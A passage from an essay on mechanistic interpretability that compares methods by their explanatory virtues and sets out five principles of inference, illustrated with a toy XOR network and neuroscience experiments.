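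Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the virtues to four methods. The simplest is clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member of each group to predict what the network does with the rest.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Falsifiable, and as simple as the researcher likes | Gives no causal mechanism and is usually inaccurate for complex models |
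| Sparse autoencoders | Researchers test them for accuracy and simplicity, including on new data | Researchers can add dictionary items without good reason, and some items hardly affect the output |
| Circuits | Causal, falsifiable and tested by intervention | Usually explain one behaviour at a time and appeal to no general laws |
| Compact proofs | Measure accuracy and simplicity together and reward causal explanations | Nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models |

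The ratings are reasonable, but they compare different kinds of method. Circuits and autoencoders produce explanations, while a compact proof evaluates an existing one. Its good rating shows that it is a demanding test, but it doesn't help researchers who don't yet have an explanation.

The framework is most useful for making vague preferences specific, such as the preference for simplicity. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder's simplicity by how few features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging it by the length of the whole description prevents unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. Changing the definition of simplicity changed which features the method found.

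Some of the definitions are less successful. "Co-explanation" is supposed to measure how well an explanation accounts for several observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each one separately:

co-explanation = log [ P(all the data | E) / product of P(each item | E) ]

In the toy network example, the data are the four outputs. The explanation "it computes XOR" gives every output a probability of 1, so the fraction is 1 and the co-explanation is log 1 = 0. A vaguer explanation, "it computes either XOR or the exact opposite, with equal probability", gives each output a probability of ½. It also gives the whole set a probability of ½, because the first output determines the other three. The product of the individual probabilities is 1/16, so the fraction is 8 and the co-explanation is 3 bits, using logarithms to base 2.

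The vaguer explanation therefore does better on this virtue. It does worse on accuracy, which the framework also counts, so it need not rank higher overall. But there is no rule for how much each virtue matters, so someone has to decide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say we should prefer an explanation with more virtues if all else is equal, but all else is rarely equal in real disputes.

Their case for seeking general laws is stronger. They warn that cataloguing a model's features could become like naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. A catalogue may be a necessary beginning, as with early microscopy, but they argue that better catalogues won't become a theory by themselves, so researchers should also look for principles that explain why networks have certain features and reuse certain circuits.

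### Five principles of inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take a different approach. Instead of scoring finished explanations, they ask what each kind of evidence entitles a researcher to conclude. A preliminary principle says that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it, as the choice of ablation did for circuits. The other five can all be illustrated with the toy network:

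1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as units, directions or circuits, as a hypothesis. No single unit is 1 whenever at least one input is on and 0 otherwise, but the direction h1 − h2 is.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses. The unit h3 contains x1, but y doesn't depend on it.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Ablating h2 on (1,1) shows that it matters. Correctly predicting an output of −1 when h2 = 1 is patched into the run on (1,0) supports the more specific claim that it subtracts 2.
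4. Distinguish the components' roles from their organisation. We can know that h1 counts and h2 detects "both" without knowing how the output combines them.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the original choice of what to study. Doubling h1's incoming weights and halving its output weight changes h1's values but not the method.

Neuroscience experiments on zebra finches illustrate the third and fourth principles. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the same region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers. The sudden loss of signals apparently disturbs other regions that normally receive them, so the disruption doesn't show that the silenced region performs the computation needed for song. Ablating part of a neural network can mislead researchers in a similar way.

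The other example concerns an area in each half of a mouse's brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced this area on one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Together, the experiments suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Neither experiment alone would have shown this, nor would knowing that both sides matter. Studying the backup name movers in GPT-2 small requires the same kind of combined experiment.

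The fifth principle also offers a way to deal with unstable features. Separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different features that occupy the same subspaces, or groups of directions. Hu and colleagues would then ask whether the subspace is the better unit of explanation. Similarly, the components that carry out a task may change during training while the algorithm stays much the same.

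The principles are useful for identifying the missing step in an argument. The Sonnet result, for example, satisfies the second principle, because changing the direction changed the model's behaviour. It doesn't satisfy the third, because the direction may do more than represent the recognition of a test. Applying the principles would also reveal a mistake that we could miss if we considered only the explanatory virtues. If the data consist only of the toy network's four outputs, the explanation "check for a difference in each direction" is accurate, fairly simple and hard to vary. But the second principle requires the network to use the distinction this explanation draws between (0,1) and (1,0), and holding h3 at 0 shows that the network doesn't use it.

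But the principles don't set a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to address all of them. Someone using h3 to monitor x1 can stop before the second principle. Someone who wants assurance could satisfy all five for a circuit and still know nothing about a dangerous mechanism elsewhere in the network. The principles also give no basis for choosing between "OR and not AND" and "count and correct" as explanations of the toy network's yes-or-no answer, since both are consistent with the results of every relevant intervention.

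Hu and colleagues also discuss scientists who study a network to learn about something outside it. A network trained on biological data might predict the data well by a method very different from the process that produced the data. Even a complete and correct account of the network would give biologists only a hypothesis to test on living things.
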